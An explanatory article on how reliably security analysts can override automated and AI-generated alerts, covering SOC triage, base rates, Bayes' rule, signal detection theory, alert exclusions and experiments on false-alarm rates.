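# When people can reliably override automated and AI-generated security alerts

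## Security alerts and what it means to override one

A security alert is an automated message that some activity on a computer or network may be an attack. Organisations record what happens on their systems and run software that searches those records for suspicious patterns. Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) then decide which of the resulting alerts matter. Most alerts concern harmless activity, so analysts spend much of the day closing them. An analyst who closes an alert after judging the activity harmless has overridden it. This is usually the right decision, but a mistake can leave an intruder in the network with nobody investigating.

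An enterprise receives upwards of 3,000 security alerts a day, and many organisations leave nearly half of them uninvestigated, according to Fuchs (2026) in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a paper from the security training organisation SANS. AI software now raises some alerts and issues verdicts on others, so people must also decide when to distrust its finding that an alert is harmless.

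### The path of one alert

Most activity on a company's systems, such as a login, a file download or a program starting, leaves a log entry. A security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers these entries from across the organisation into one place. Endpoint detection and response tools (EDR) monitor the programs running on individual laptops and servers, and intrusion detection systems monitor network traffic. All of these can raise alerts, and many use detection rules to do so. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) defines a detection rule as a standing query, a pattern that the software tests against every incoming record.

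One common rule looks for "impossible travel", where the same account logs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time between logins. The version in Elastic's *M365 Identity Login from Impossible Travel Location* runs every five minutes over recent Microsoft 365 login records and marks each match as medium severity, with a risk score of 47.

Roden and Layman (2020) built 73 alerts of this type for the experiments in *Cry Wolf*, modelling them on real ones from a university SOC. In one, an account logs in from Seattle and from Moscow 1.75 hours apart. The alert lists four successful logins and one failed login from Seattle, and eleven successful and three failed from Moscow. It also gives an ordinary internet provider in both cities and a zero per cent likelihood that the user was on a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a person appear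 to be in another country.

The alert joins a queue, where a first-line or "tier 1" analyst picks it up for triage, a quick first judgement of whether it needs investigation. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes this job from the experience of team members who worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. The analyst claims the alert, reads its details, looks up the internet addresses in reputation services and internal databases, records the findings, then closes the alert or escalates it. The team timed eight alerts handled by hand, and each took between 9 and 18 minutes.

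For the Seattle and Moscow login, Roden and Layman supply a playbook, a written guide of the kind many SOCs keep. It rates Moscow a city of high concern, gives typical travel times between cities, and explains that a login through an ordinary internet provider implies the person is physically there. Two people seem to be using one account, so the right decision is to escalate. Another alert has logins from Miami and London only 0.9 hours apart, which looks just as impossible on the measure that triggers the rule. The Miami login came through a mobile carrier, however, and a phone abroad may first route its traffic through its home country. The most likely explanation is one traveller in London with a laptop and an American phone, so the right decision is to close the alert.

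An escalated alert goes to a tier 2 analyst, who has more time for it and often more access to internal systems. Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and "threat hunting", which means searching for intruders that no alert has exposed. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may receive no further review, so a mistaken closure lets the attack continue, while a mistaken escalation takes up somebody's time.

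### The four outcomes

Each alert either does or does not reflect an attack, and the analyst either escalates or closes it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Analyst escalates | Analyst closes |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | Attack caught | Attack missed |
| No attack | False alarm upheld | False alarm dismissed |

One group in Roden and Layman's experiment saw 50 alerts, of which 7 were real attacks and 43 were false alarms. A hypothetical analyst who escalates 5 of the attacks and 8 of the false alarms can illustrate the standard measures.

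- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are real attacks before anyone looks at the evidence: 7 of 50, or 14%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of real attacks that the analyst catches: 5 of 7, or 71%.
- **Precision** is the share of escalations that are real attacks: 5 of 13, or 38%.
- **Specificity** is the share of false alarms that the analyst dismisses: 35 of 43, or 81%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate of attacks, even when sensitivity does not. If the same analyst reviews a queue with far fewer attacks, most escalations will be mistaken, even if the analyst's skill has not changed.

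The same measures apply to the detection rule, but they cover all logins, not just the suspicious ones. If a rule raises an alert on 90% of attacks and the analyst escalates 71% of those alerts, together they catch about 64% of attacks. Many alerts also go unreviewed. In the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) count these separately, as an "uninvestigated rate". Leaving an alert unread helps an attacker as much as wrongly dismissing it, but it is not an override because nobody made a decision.

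### Two directions of override

A person can override a machine by dismissing its alarm or by rejecting its all-clear. Research on warning systems has long treated these separately. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished compliance with a warning system from reliance on it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) defines compliance as responding to an alarm and taking the action it calls for, and reliance as treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. Frequent false alarms reduce compliance, and frequent misses reduce reliance. Evidence of how well people dismiss false alarms therefore does not show how well they catch a machine's misses.

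A security system can give an all-clear in two ways, one of which is to raise no alert. *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel* (2022), posted on Microsoft's security blog under the name assafyatziv, describes a detector that learns each user's usual places, devices and activities. When it finds two logins from distant countries, it classifies each visit as normal or suspicious, and it suppresses the alert if both look normal. This spares analysts many alerts about travelling phones, but an intruder whose session resembled the employee's habits might also produce no alert. Only a threat hunter could then override the all-clear.

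The other form is an explicit verdict of "benign" on an existing alert. Banstola and colleagues built an AI assistant that investigates an alert and drafts a report with a verdict, its reasoning and the evidence it gathered. The analyst reviews the draft and can have the assistant investigate again with new instructions, so someone sees the verdict and can override it.

In some systems, analysts do not see every alert. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) examined about 73,000 alerts that AI tools had set off at customers of Intezer, a company that sells automated triage. The platform escalated 5.4% of them to a person and closed 81.7% without any analyst seeing them, so analysts could not catch any that it closed wrongly.

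### Overriding an alert before it happens

An analyst who keeps closing the same false alarm will eventually want to stop it from appearing, usually by adding an exclusion, a condition under which the detection rule raises no alert. An exclusion is also an override, made once and applied to every later case that meets the condition.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran trace the history of one rule in a public collection of detection rules. It raised an alert whenever somebody deleted or disabled important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of Defender, its built-in antivirus program. Upgrades to Defender remove those tasks and add them again, so every upgrade set off the rule. In December 2022 a maintainer excluded all accounts whose names end in a dollar sign, which marks a machine's account rather than a person's. The fix was sensible, but it applies to any deletion by a machine account,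 whatever the cause, and the rule sets no date for reconsidering it. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions in the collection remain in force three years after they are added.

Products differ in how easily they make an override permanent. In Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, an exception that an analyst creates from an alert expires after 24 hours by default to reduce missed attacks, according to the documentation. Until then, Sentinel closes matching alerts and records the reason, so the closures can be audited. If engineers instead edit the rule itself, the excluded activity produces no alert to review. WithSecure's *Closed Resolutions for Broad Context Detections* includes a category for alerts that the system closed automatically because they matched an earlier false positive. An analyst who wrongly labels one alert a false positive can therefore cause later matching alerts to be closed too.

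### Why rates of "false positives" are hard to compare

Security staff use "false positive" to mean at least two things. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, found that some analysts reserve the term for an alarm with no real security event behind it. They call an alarm a benign trigger when the rule worked as written but the activity had a legitimate business purpose. Most of the alarms in the title's 99% were benign triggers. A false alarm, in the plainest usage, is any alert on activity that is not an attack, including a benign trigger. This usage also suits a comparison across fields.

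Excluding benign triggers, which are correct matches on activity with a business justification, can halve a published false positive rate. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from one working SOC in which 0.01% of alerts came from true attacks and 49% were benign triggers. That SOC's false positive rate is 99.99% if benign triggers count as false positives and about 51% if they don't.

The labels that analysts must choose from when they close a case do not settle whether an alert was a false positive or a benign trigger. According to Microsoft, Sentinel offers "Benign Positive – suspicious but expected" and two kinds of false positive, one for incorrect alert logic and one for incorrect data. Microsoft's Defender products file expected activity under "Informational, expected activity". The monitoring company Expel also separates "benign" from "false positive", and its example of a false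 positive is a login from a Kentucky address that a rule flagged as foreign. The Miami and London alert could plausibly be either. The rule matched two real logins, which suggests a benign trigger, but nobody was in Miami, which suggests a false positive caused by bad location data.

Error rates for the same queue of alerts also depend on the denominator. Roden and Layman's "false alarm rate" is the share of alerts that are false, which is 43 of 50 in the example above, or 86%. The "false positive rate" of Ndichu and colleagues is the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly label malicious, which is 8 of 43 for the analyst in the example, or 19%. Designers of detectors commonly divide false alarms by all harmless events. If the 43 false alarms came from a million harmless logins, that rate is 0.0043%.

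### Where AI comes in

AI can raise a security alert, as Microsoft's detector does when a login departs from the user's learned profile. It can also judge alerts raised by other software. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of setting up a language model to do this, using 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario. Each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Their own design, in which a separate AI agent challenges each proposed decision, missed 3.1%.

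AI tools also trigger detectors by doing their ordinary work. Coding agents open command shells, read stored passwords and download software, much as an intruder would. Fishbein classed 94.1% of the alerts in the Intezer data as noise. One cause was the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop application, which triggered a rule named "Ransomware Operations detected". A coding agent can therefore trigger an alert that an AI triage system closes, with no person involved in either step.

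### What counts as reliable

To judge whether people override alerts well, we need to know both how often they correctly dismiss false alarms and how often they wrongly dismiss real attacks. An analyst who closes every alert dismisses all the false alarms but also misses every real attack. The share of alerts that people override is much easier to collect, but we can't work out either rate from it. Suppose three analysts each receive the 50 alerts described earlier, and each closes 37 of them.

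| | Alerts closed | False alarms correctly dismissed | Attacks wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 37 of 50 (74%) | 37 of 43 (86%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Analyst B | 37 of 50 (74%) | 35 of 43 (81%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Analyst C | 37 of 50 (74%) | 30 of 43 (70%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |

Measures of trust in automation can have the same gap. For example, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* computes compliance as the share of the machine's alarms that participants confirmed, and reliance as the share of its all-clears that they accepted. Both formulas count agreement with the machine, whether or not it was right.

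The two figures also apply to all-clears. Accepting a mistaken all-clear counts as wrongly dismissing an attack, and rejecting a correct one counts as upholding a false alarm.

Experimenters know which alerts are attacks because they planted them. A working SOC can estimate its precision by checking what became of the alerts it escalated. Finding out how many attacks its analysts closed is harder, because the SOC has to reopen closed alerts or wait for a breach to come to light.

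## What probability and attention limits predict

Attacks are so rare among the events a network records that even a good detector raises mostly false alarms, and a small team has time to read only a few of the alerts. Probability theory gives the size of this problem, a rule for when to dismiss an alert, and a condition that an analyst's second look must meet to be useful.

### Why most alerts are false

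Axelsson (2000) explains the base-rate fallacy with a medical test in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, it correctly identifies 99 of the 100 who are sick but also gives a positive result for 9,999 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they ignore the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

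Bayes' rule gives the general formula, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alert | attack) + P(no attack) × P(alert | no attack)]

The share of alerts that are real depends on the base rate of attacks, the detector's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, here meaning the share of harmless events that set it off. When the base rate is very low, the false-alarm rate matters far more than sensitivity. Axelsson imagined a small site with one security officer, a million log records a day and two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If a detector caught all 20 of those records and flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alerts would be real. Lowering its sensitivity to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but raising its false-alarm rate to one in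 1,000, with sensitivity still perfect, would reduce it to about 2%.

Axelsson reviewed published results for detectors, several of which had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for this site. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that detectors of unusual behaviour had improved at most tenfold in the two decades since, while data volume had grown by more than that.

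### One day of alerts

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are malicious, each a separate attack. The detector catches 90% of attacks and fires on 0.3% of harmless events.

- It raises 18 alerts on the 20 attacks and misses 2.
- It raises about 3,000 alerts on the 999,980 harmless events.
- Of the 3,018 alerts, 18 are real, which is 0.6%, or one in 168.

That is a generous figure beside the 0.01% that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite from one working SOC.

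If each alert takes five minutes, an analyst can read 96 in an eight-hour shift. Reading all 3,018 would take 32 analysts. One analyst who picks alerts at random would leave about 97% of them unread and would see no real attacks on more than half of days.

Erbacher did a similar calculation for a large network that receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day, also allowing five minutes per alert. With false alarms on 0.37% of packets, the small units in which data travels, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on duty at once. The figure is extreme because each packet is judged separately, and Erbacher accepts that a detector working on whole sessions would do better. Some researchers argue that analysts can skip most false alarms at a glance. Erbacher replies that nobody has validated this, and that researchers should study false alarms as closely as detected attacks.

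### Why the accuracy of dismissals is a poor measure

Now suppose the site has enough analysts to read every alert, and that they dismiss 95% of false alarms and 10% of real attacks. On an average day, they correctly dismiss 2,850 false alarms and wrongly dismiss 1.8 attacks. About 99.9% of their dismissals are correct, even though they dismiss a tenth of the attacks that the detector caught. Other ways of handling the same queue would give almost as high a percentage of correct dismissals.

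| | False alarms dismissed (of 3,000) | Attacks dismissed (of 18) | Dismissals that are correct | All decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts in the example | 2,850 | 1.8 | 99.94% | 95.0% |
| Analysts who miss half the attacks | 2,850 | 9 | 99.69% | 94.7% |
| Someone who tosses a coin | 1,500 | 9 | 99.40% | 50.0% |
| Someone who dismisses everything | 3,000 | 18 | 99.40% | 99.4% |

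Because 99.4% of the alerts are false, any policy that does at least as well as chance will be right in at least 99.4% of its dismissals. Accuracy across all decisions is an even worse measure, since the person who dismisses everything then scores higher than the skilled analysts. Erbacher makes the same objection to using accuracy to measure detectors. Harmless events that a detector correctly ignores have no value to a defender, but they are so numerous that they dominate the score.

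The same numbers make audits difficult. About one in 1,584 dismissed alerts is a real attack, so a supervisor who reopens 100 dismissed alerts at random has only a 6% chance of finding one. An audit of that size that finds no attacks is almost no evidence that the analysts are catching them.

### When dismissing is the cheaper choice

An analyst can make a correct decision that turns out badly, so a standard for dismissals should depend on what the analyst knew at the time. Let p be the probability that the alert is a real attack, given all the evidence so far. Let L be the loss from dismissing a real attack, and C the cost of investigating. Dismissing the alert costs p × L on average. Investigating costs C, whatever the result. Dismissing is therefore cheaper when

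p × L < C, or equivalently p < C ÷ L.

This assumes that the investigation would find a real attack in time to prevent the loss. If it succeeded only 90% of the time, p × L would shrink by a tenth, and dismissing the alert would be right slightly more often.

In the example, the probability p that an unread alert is a real attack is one in 168. Spending five minutes reading the alert is worthwhile if dismissing a real attack would do more harm than losing 14 hours of an analyst's time (168 times five minutes). Most serious intrusions would easily exceed that, so by this rule analysts should read every alert, which takes 32 people.

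A lone analyst who reads one alert gives up the chance to read another, so the analyst should rank alerts by p × L and work down the list until the shift ends. *Queue & AI* (2026) mathematically models a related problem, in which people check AI-written drafts while other work waits. In the model, checking is worthwhile only above a certain risk of error, and congestion raises that threshold. Reviewers should then accept more drafts unchecked and spend less effort on the rest. By the same logic, an overloaded analyst may be right to dismiss an alert that a colleague with a short queue should investigate.

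Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a slightly different rule, which charges for investigating only when the alert proves false. The analyst escalates if

p ≥ cost of a false escalation ÷ (cost of a false escalation + cost of a missed attack).

When a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false escalation, the threshold for escalating an alert is one in eleven, or about 9%. A threshold of 50% would be right only if both mistakes were equally harmful. The average alert in the example has a 0.6% probability of being a real attack, so an analyst who knew only that the detector had fired should dismiss all 3,018 alerts. If a missed attack were 1,000 times as harmful as a false escalation, the analyst should dismiss none. The right policy therefore depends heavily on this ratio, which someone has to estimate.

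The rule also applies after the analyst has looked at an alert. In the example, a dismissed alert still has a one in 1,584 chance of being real. If a fuller investigation takes an hour, the average dismissal is justified only when the loss from a missed attack would be equivalent to less than 1,584 hours of work. At a site where the loss would be greater, the analysts are dismissing too many alerts, even though 99.9% of their dismissals are correct.

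### What a second look has to add

Bayes' rule is easier to follow in odds. The odds of an attack after seeing some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by a likelihood ratio: how probable that evidence is in an attack, divided by how probable it is in harmless activity. For the example, the steps are:

1. Before any alert, the odds of an attack are 20 to 999,980, or about 1 to 50,000.
2. An alert is 300 times as likely for an attack as for a harmless event (90% ÷ 0.3%), so it raises the odds to 1 to 167.
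3. The analyst's judgement of "attack" is 18 times as likely for a real attack as for a false alarm (90% ÷ 5%), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 9.
4. If the analyst instead judges the alert harmless, the ratio is about 0.105 (10% ÷ 95%), and the odds fall to about 1 to 1,583.

Steps 3 and 4 compare real attacks with harmless events *that also set off the detector*, so a second look needs new evidence. In Roden and Layman's impossible-travel alerts, confirming that nobody could get from Seattle to Moscow in time adds nothing, because the journeys in the false alarms look just as impossible. The likelihood ratio is one, so the odds don't change. The type of internet provider does change the odds, because a mobile carrier is a common innocent explanation.

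New evidence can include details that the detector had but discarded. A simple alert reduces many facts to a yes or no, so an analyst may learn more by returning to the original records. The analyst's evidence may also overlap only partly with the detector's. Douer and Meyer's *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) requires that the two sources be imperfectly correlated, since otherwise one would be redundant.

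The same condition applies when people reject a machine's all-clear. Suppose an AI system triages the 3,018 alerts with the same error rates as the analysts. It would close about 2,852 of them, including 1.8 attacks. A human reviewer with equally good but independent evidence would recover 1.6 of those attacks and reopen about 140 false alarms. A reviewer who saw only the evidence the AI used, and weighed it the same way, would recover none. Either reviewer would need about 30 shifts to read one day's closures, nearly as many as it would take to read all the alerts without the AI.

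### Separating skill from willingness to say "attack"

Two analysts may escalate different numbers of alerts because one is better at recognising attacks or because one is more willing to escalate when unsure. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) say the main advantage of signal detection theory is that it measures accuracy and bias independently, for a person, a machine or both together.

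Signal detection theory treats each case as producing some amount of evidence for an attack. Attacks usually produce more evidence than harmless cases, but the two distributions overlap. In the standard version, both are bell curves of the same width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, measures how well the observer can tell attacks from harmless cases and is written d′ ("d-prime"). At a d′ of zero, the observer cannot tell them apart. The observer picks a cutoff and says "attack" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Moving the cutoff trades missed attacks against false alarms without changing d′.

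Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula for recovering d′ from an observer's results:

d′ = z(share of attacks called attacks) − z(share of harmless cases called attacks)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The analysts in the example, who escalate 90% of attacks and 5% of false alarms, have a d′ of 2.9. The table shows how analysts with that skill would perform at three cutoffs. The last column uses the theory's formula for the best cutoff, which depends on the base rate and how much harm each of the two mistakes does.

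| Willingness to escalate | Attacks missed (of 18) | False alarms escalated (of 3,000) | Cost of a miss, relative to a false escalation, that would justify this cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.9 (27%) | 30 (1%) | 13 times |
| As in the example | 1.8 (10%) | 150 (5%) | 98 times |
| High | 0.2 (1%) | about 820 (27%) | about 2,100 times |

Analysts who are told to escalate less will therefore make fewer false escalations but miss more attacks, even though their ability to tell attacks from harmless activity hasn't changed. Training, more time or better data could reduce both kinds of mistake by improving that ability, which d′ measures.

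### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

A person who works with an alarm needs two cutoffs for how much additional evidence is enough to act, one for when the alarm sounds and one for when it stays silent. An alarm makes an attack more probable and silence makes it less probable, so the cutoff should be lower after an alarm. Compliance, or acting on alarms, depends on the first cutoff, and reliance, or trusting silence, depends on the second. Meyer had suggested this distinction before the 2004 paper, in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), after an experiment in which people made poor use of both valid and invalid warnings.

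Meyer and Kuchar analyse a case where the person and the alarm each have a d′ of 1 and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. On a scale where harmless cases centre on −0.5 and signals on +0.5, the person's best cutoff without the alarm is −0.69. It should fall to −1.32 when the alarm sounds and rise to 0.31 when it is silent. Someone who ignores the alarm uses the same cutoff in both situations, and a wider gap between the two cutoffs means the person is giving the alarm more weight.

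Changing an alarm's sensitivity pushes reliance (trusting its silence) and compliance (responding to its alarms) in opposite directions. Designers often make alarms sensitive because they fear misses more than false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, explain that operators should then trust silence more, because the system misses little, but respond less to alarms, because so many are false. Axelsson expected that a security officer would learn to ignore all alerts if few were true, but knew of no experiments on this in computer security. Later experiments have measured how false-alarm rates affect people.

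When attacks are rare, a detector's silence is nearly always correct, even if the detector is broken. In the example, the detector stays silent on 996,982 events, of which 2 are attacks, so its silence is correct 99.9998% of the time. A broken detector that never fired would still be correct 99.998% of the time, because only 20 events in a million are malicious. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. An analyst who checked events that raised no alert at random, at five minutes each, would need about 41,500 hours to find one attack. A threat hunter therefore needs a lead, such as a newly reported attack method, that makes some of these events much more suspicious than others.

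### A person placed behind an alarm

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to aircraft, factories and power plants, where an automatic monitor alerts a person who then checks the situation. They treated the person and the machine as two detectors receiving partly correlated, noisy information. Designers normally choose the alarm threshold at which the machine performs best on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best for the person and machine together, and that allowing for the operator's workload could greatly improve the whole system.

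The worked example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose engineers raise the detector's threshold, leaving its d′ unchanged, until it fires on only 0.01% of harmless events.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected (of 20) | 18 | 12.4 |
| Alerts per day | 3,018 | 112 |
| Attacks caught by one analyst reading 96 alerts at random | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| Attacks caught if analysts read every alert | 16.2 | 11.2 |

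The stricter detector misses more attacks, but a lone analyst catches about 18 times as many with it as with the original threshold. With 32 analysts, the original threshold is better. A hospital study, *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), makes a similar point about warnings for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When staff can check only some patients, the algorithm that is best overall at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it may not be the one that helps most.

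Even a person with unlimited time may add little to an automated alarm. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible d′ for a person who sees a yes-or-no alarm and also has independent information.

| Person's d′ | Alarm's d′ | Best possible d′ together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 |

The gain from combining a person and a machine is largest when they are about equally good. These figures are probably too high for real settings, because people and machines often see correlated information. They also depend on the person giving the alarm exactly the right weight. The pair can do worse than whichever of them is better alone if a much less skilled person overrules the machine, or if a more skilled person defers to it.

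Douer and Meyer observed the first of these in an experiment with 60 students. The students judged whether rectangles came from a longer or a shorter group, and an automatic classifier helped them by showing a red or green light. Some students had a d′ of 1 on their own and worked with a classifier whose d′ was 2.3. Their combined d′ with the classifier averaged 2.0, so they would have done better by always following the light.

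In some settings the best policy is never to override. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes an operator whose alarm indicates that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Given the consequences of each kind of mistake, the alarm is so much more reliable than the operator that the operator should obey it even when it seems wrong. Security alerts are at the other extreme when only 0.6% of them are real, because obeying every alert would mean about 3,000 mistakes a day. An AI's all-clears could be closer to the milk container case if the AI is much better than its reviewer at telling attacks from harmless activity.

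### A model in which human review lowers detection

In a simulation from September 2026, having people review every alert reduced the number of attacks caught. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models three AI-assisted detectors, for network traffic, individual computers and industrial equipment, which together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. As the share of alerts that analysts review rises from 12% to 100%, the probability of acting on a harmless event falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the probability of detecting an attack also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

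Aljumaily and colleagues calculated these figures from assumed error rates rather than observing them in a SOC. They assume that analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks they review and wrongly uphold 5% of the false alarms. With full review, detection is 0.984 × 0.90 = 0.885, and the false-alarm figure is 0.143 × 0.05 = 0.007. The model also assumes that the system acts automatically on every alert nobody reviews. A reviewer can therefore cancel a correct response but never add one, so any analyst who makes mistakes must lower detection.

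Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all, but their equations for review do not produce that result on their own. Both probabilities change linearly with the amount of review, so if each mistake and each review has a fixed cost, the best choice is always to review everything or nothing. If analysts' time were free, full review would be better than no review unless a missed attack cost more than about 67 times as much as acting on a harmless event. That ratio uses the model's base rate of 2%, and it rises to about 69,000 at the worked example's rate of 20 attacks per million events, because the unreviewed system would act on some 143,000 harmless events a day.

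The model may also overestimate how well analysts dismiss false alarms. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, includes a human baseline drawn from SOC data. In that baseline, Tier 2 analysts recognise about 85–90% of real attacks, close to the model's assumption, but reject only 70–80% of false alarms, while the model assumes 95%. At those rates, full review would leave a false-alarm probability of 0.03 to 0.04, about five times the published figure.

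The assumption about unreviewed alerts matters most. If unread alerts instead wait in the queue and count as missed, the model's numbers give a detection probability of only 0.11 when analysts review 12% of alerts, and 0.885 when they review them all. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that more human review would be better if automatic responses were less reliable. They also note that analysts who read the highest-priority alerts first would probably do better than the model's reviewers, who pick alerts at random.

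## Experiments on false-alarm rates and rare attacks

When two researchers gave people a queue of mostly false alarms, the people escalated about twice as many alerts as there were attacks. Axelsson had expected in 2000 that a security officer would instead learn to ignore alerts if few of them were true. But in experiments with rarer attacks or less time, people missed more of the attacks.

### Half the alerts false, or 86% of them

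In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) used the impossible-travel alerts described earlier. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing mailing lists, two security courses and the IT security office, and excluded one who failed an attention check. The other 51 each played a junior analyst and judged 50 alerts. They randomly assigned 25 people to a queue in which half the alerts were false and 26 to a queue in which 86% were false.

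All participants first practised on five alerts with explained answers, and they could open the playbook at any time. According to Roden and Layman, the playbook warned that "a few, many, or all" of the alerts might be false, but nobody told participants the actual rate or whether their decisions were right. They had no time limit.

| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and false alarms in the queue | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
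| Sensitivity, median (mean) | 83% (78%) | 86% (69%) |
| Precision, median (mean) | 80% (80%) | 33% (42%) |
| Minutes to finish, median | 13.4 | 18.8 |
| False alarms escalated, calculated from the means | 28% | 23% |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant. The difference in sensitivity was not, but that doesn't rule out a real loss. Mean sensitivity was nine points lower in the 86% group, and each person saw only seven attacks, so one extra miss lowered a person's sensitivity by 14 points. Individual results in both groups ranged from fewer than a third of attacks caught to all of them.

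Nearly all of the fall in precision follows from Bayes' rule, because the 86% group had more false alarms to judge. If the 50% group had worked through the 86% group's queue with its habits unchanged, its precision would have been about 31%. Layman and Roden partly attribute the fall to a change in behaviour, and one participant in the 86% group reported escalating many doubtful alerts "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". But the last row of the table shows that this group was, if anything, slightly less willing to escalate a false alarm.

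The 86% group did not become much stricter. It escalated about 15 alerts per person when only 7 were attacks, while the 50% group escalated about 26 when 25 were attacks. Whether 15 is too many depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a needless escalation. If it does ten times as much, two needless escalations for every attack caught do modest harm by comparison.

The 86% group also took longer over each alert, averaging 21.4 seconds against 15.6. Layman and Roden suggest that people who saw few attacks were slower to learn what one looks like. Another possible explanation is that false alarms take longer to judge because the analyst has to find the innocent explanation, but Layman and Roden did not compare the times for real and false alarms.

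Some mistakes came more from missing knowledge than from caution. In the 50% group, Roden and Layman found four especially misleading alerts of the same type as the Miami and London login, where a traveller's phone connects through its home country. The playbook explains this near its end, and they suspect that people had not read or remembered the explanation. Two other misleading alerts involved trips between European cities that were barely possible in the time available.

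### Alarms whose reliability people know

The idea that false alarms make people stop responding comes mostly from work outside computer security. Layman and Roden summarise experiments by Bliss (2003), Gérard and Manzey (2010) and Guenzler and Manzey (2013), who told people that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. People complied with the alarm about as often as it was right, a pattern psychologists call probability matching.

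Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot check the alarm. If 75% of alarms are correct and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a person who responds to every alarm makes the right choice 75% of the time, while one who matches by responding to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). At the rates in the previous section's worked example, an analyst who matched would respond to a random 18 of the 3,018 daily alerts and find a real attack only about one day in nine.

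How people respond to an alarm depends on whether they can verify it. Bliss, and Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), found that operators without enough information to confirm an alarm tend to either obey all alarms or ignore all of them. Operators who can investigate do so more often when they know the system is unreliable, which slows their responses.

This may explain why the 86% group kept escalating. Matching would have meant escalating 7 alerts instead of 15, but the participants did not know the rate, and each alert came with six kinds of information to compare with the playbook. When an alert comes with evidence, people can check it rather than just obey or ignore it. Where a SOC's alerts include too little evidence to check, or its analysts have no time to check them, the older experiments are probably the better guide.

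A detector's reliability does not always have a measurable effect. In a master's thesis, *A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation and Reliability*, Cooke (2019) gave 172 psychology students a simulated intrusion detector that was 60%, 80% or 95% reliable. Some students had a detector that flagged events liberally, some had a conservative one, and some had both. Cooke found no difference between conditions in the students' performance or their awareness of what was happening on the network. The students may have been too new to the task for the detector's quality to matter.

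### When attacks become very rare

In Layman and Roden's harder condition, one alert in seven was an attack, far more than most SOCs see. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested lower rates. Their participants did simulated clerical work on 300 emails that contained sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 20%, 5% or 1% of the emails (60, 15 or 3 messages).

Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. This is an example of the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer. In a logarithmic pattern, each halving of the attack rate lowers accuracy by about the same amount, so going from 2% to 1% lowers it about as much as going from 20% to 10%.

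The evidence is thin at the 1% rate, which matters most. The sample was 33 students, according to the security company Kaspersky. If they were spread evenly over the three rates, the 1% group saw only 33 attacks in total.

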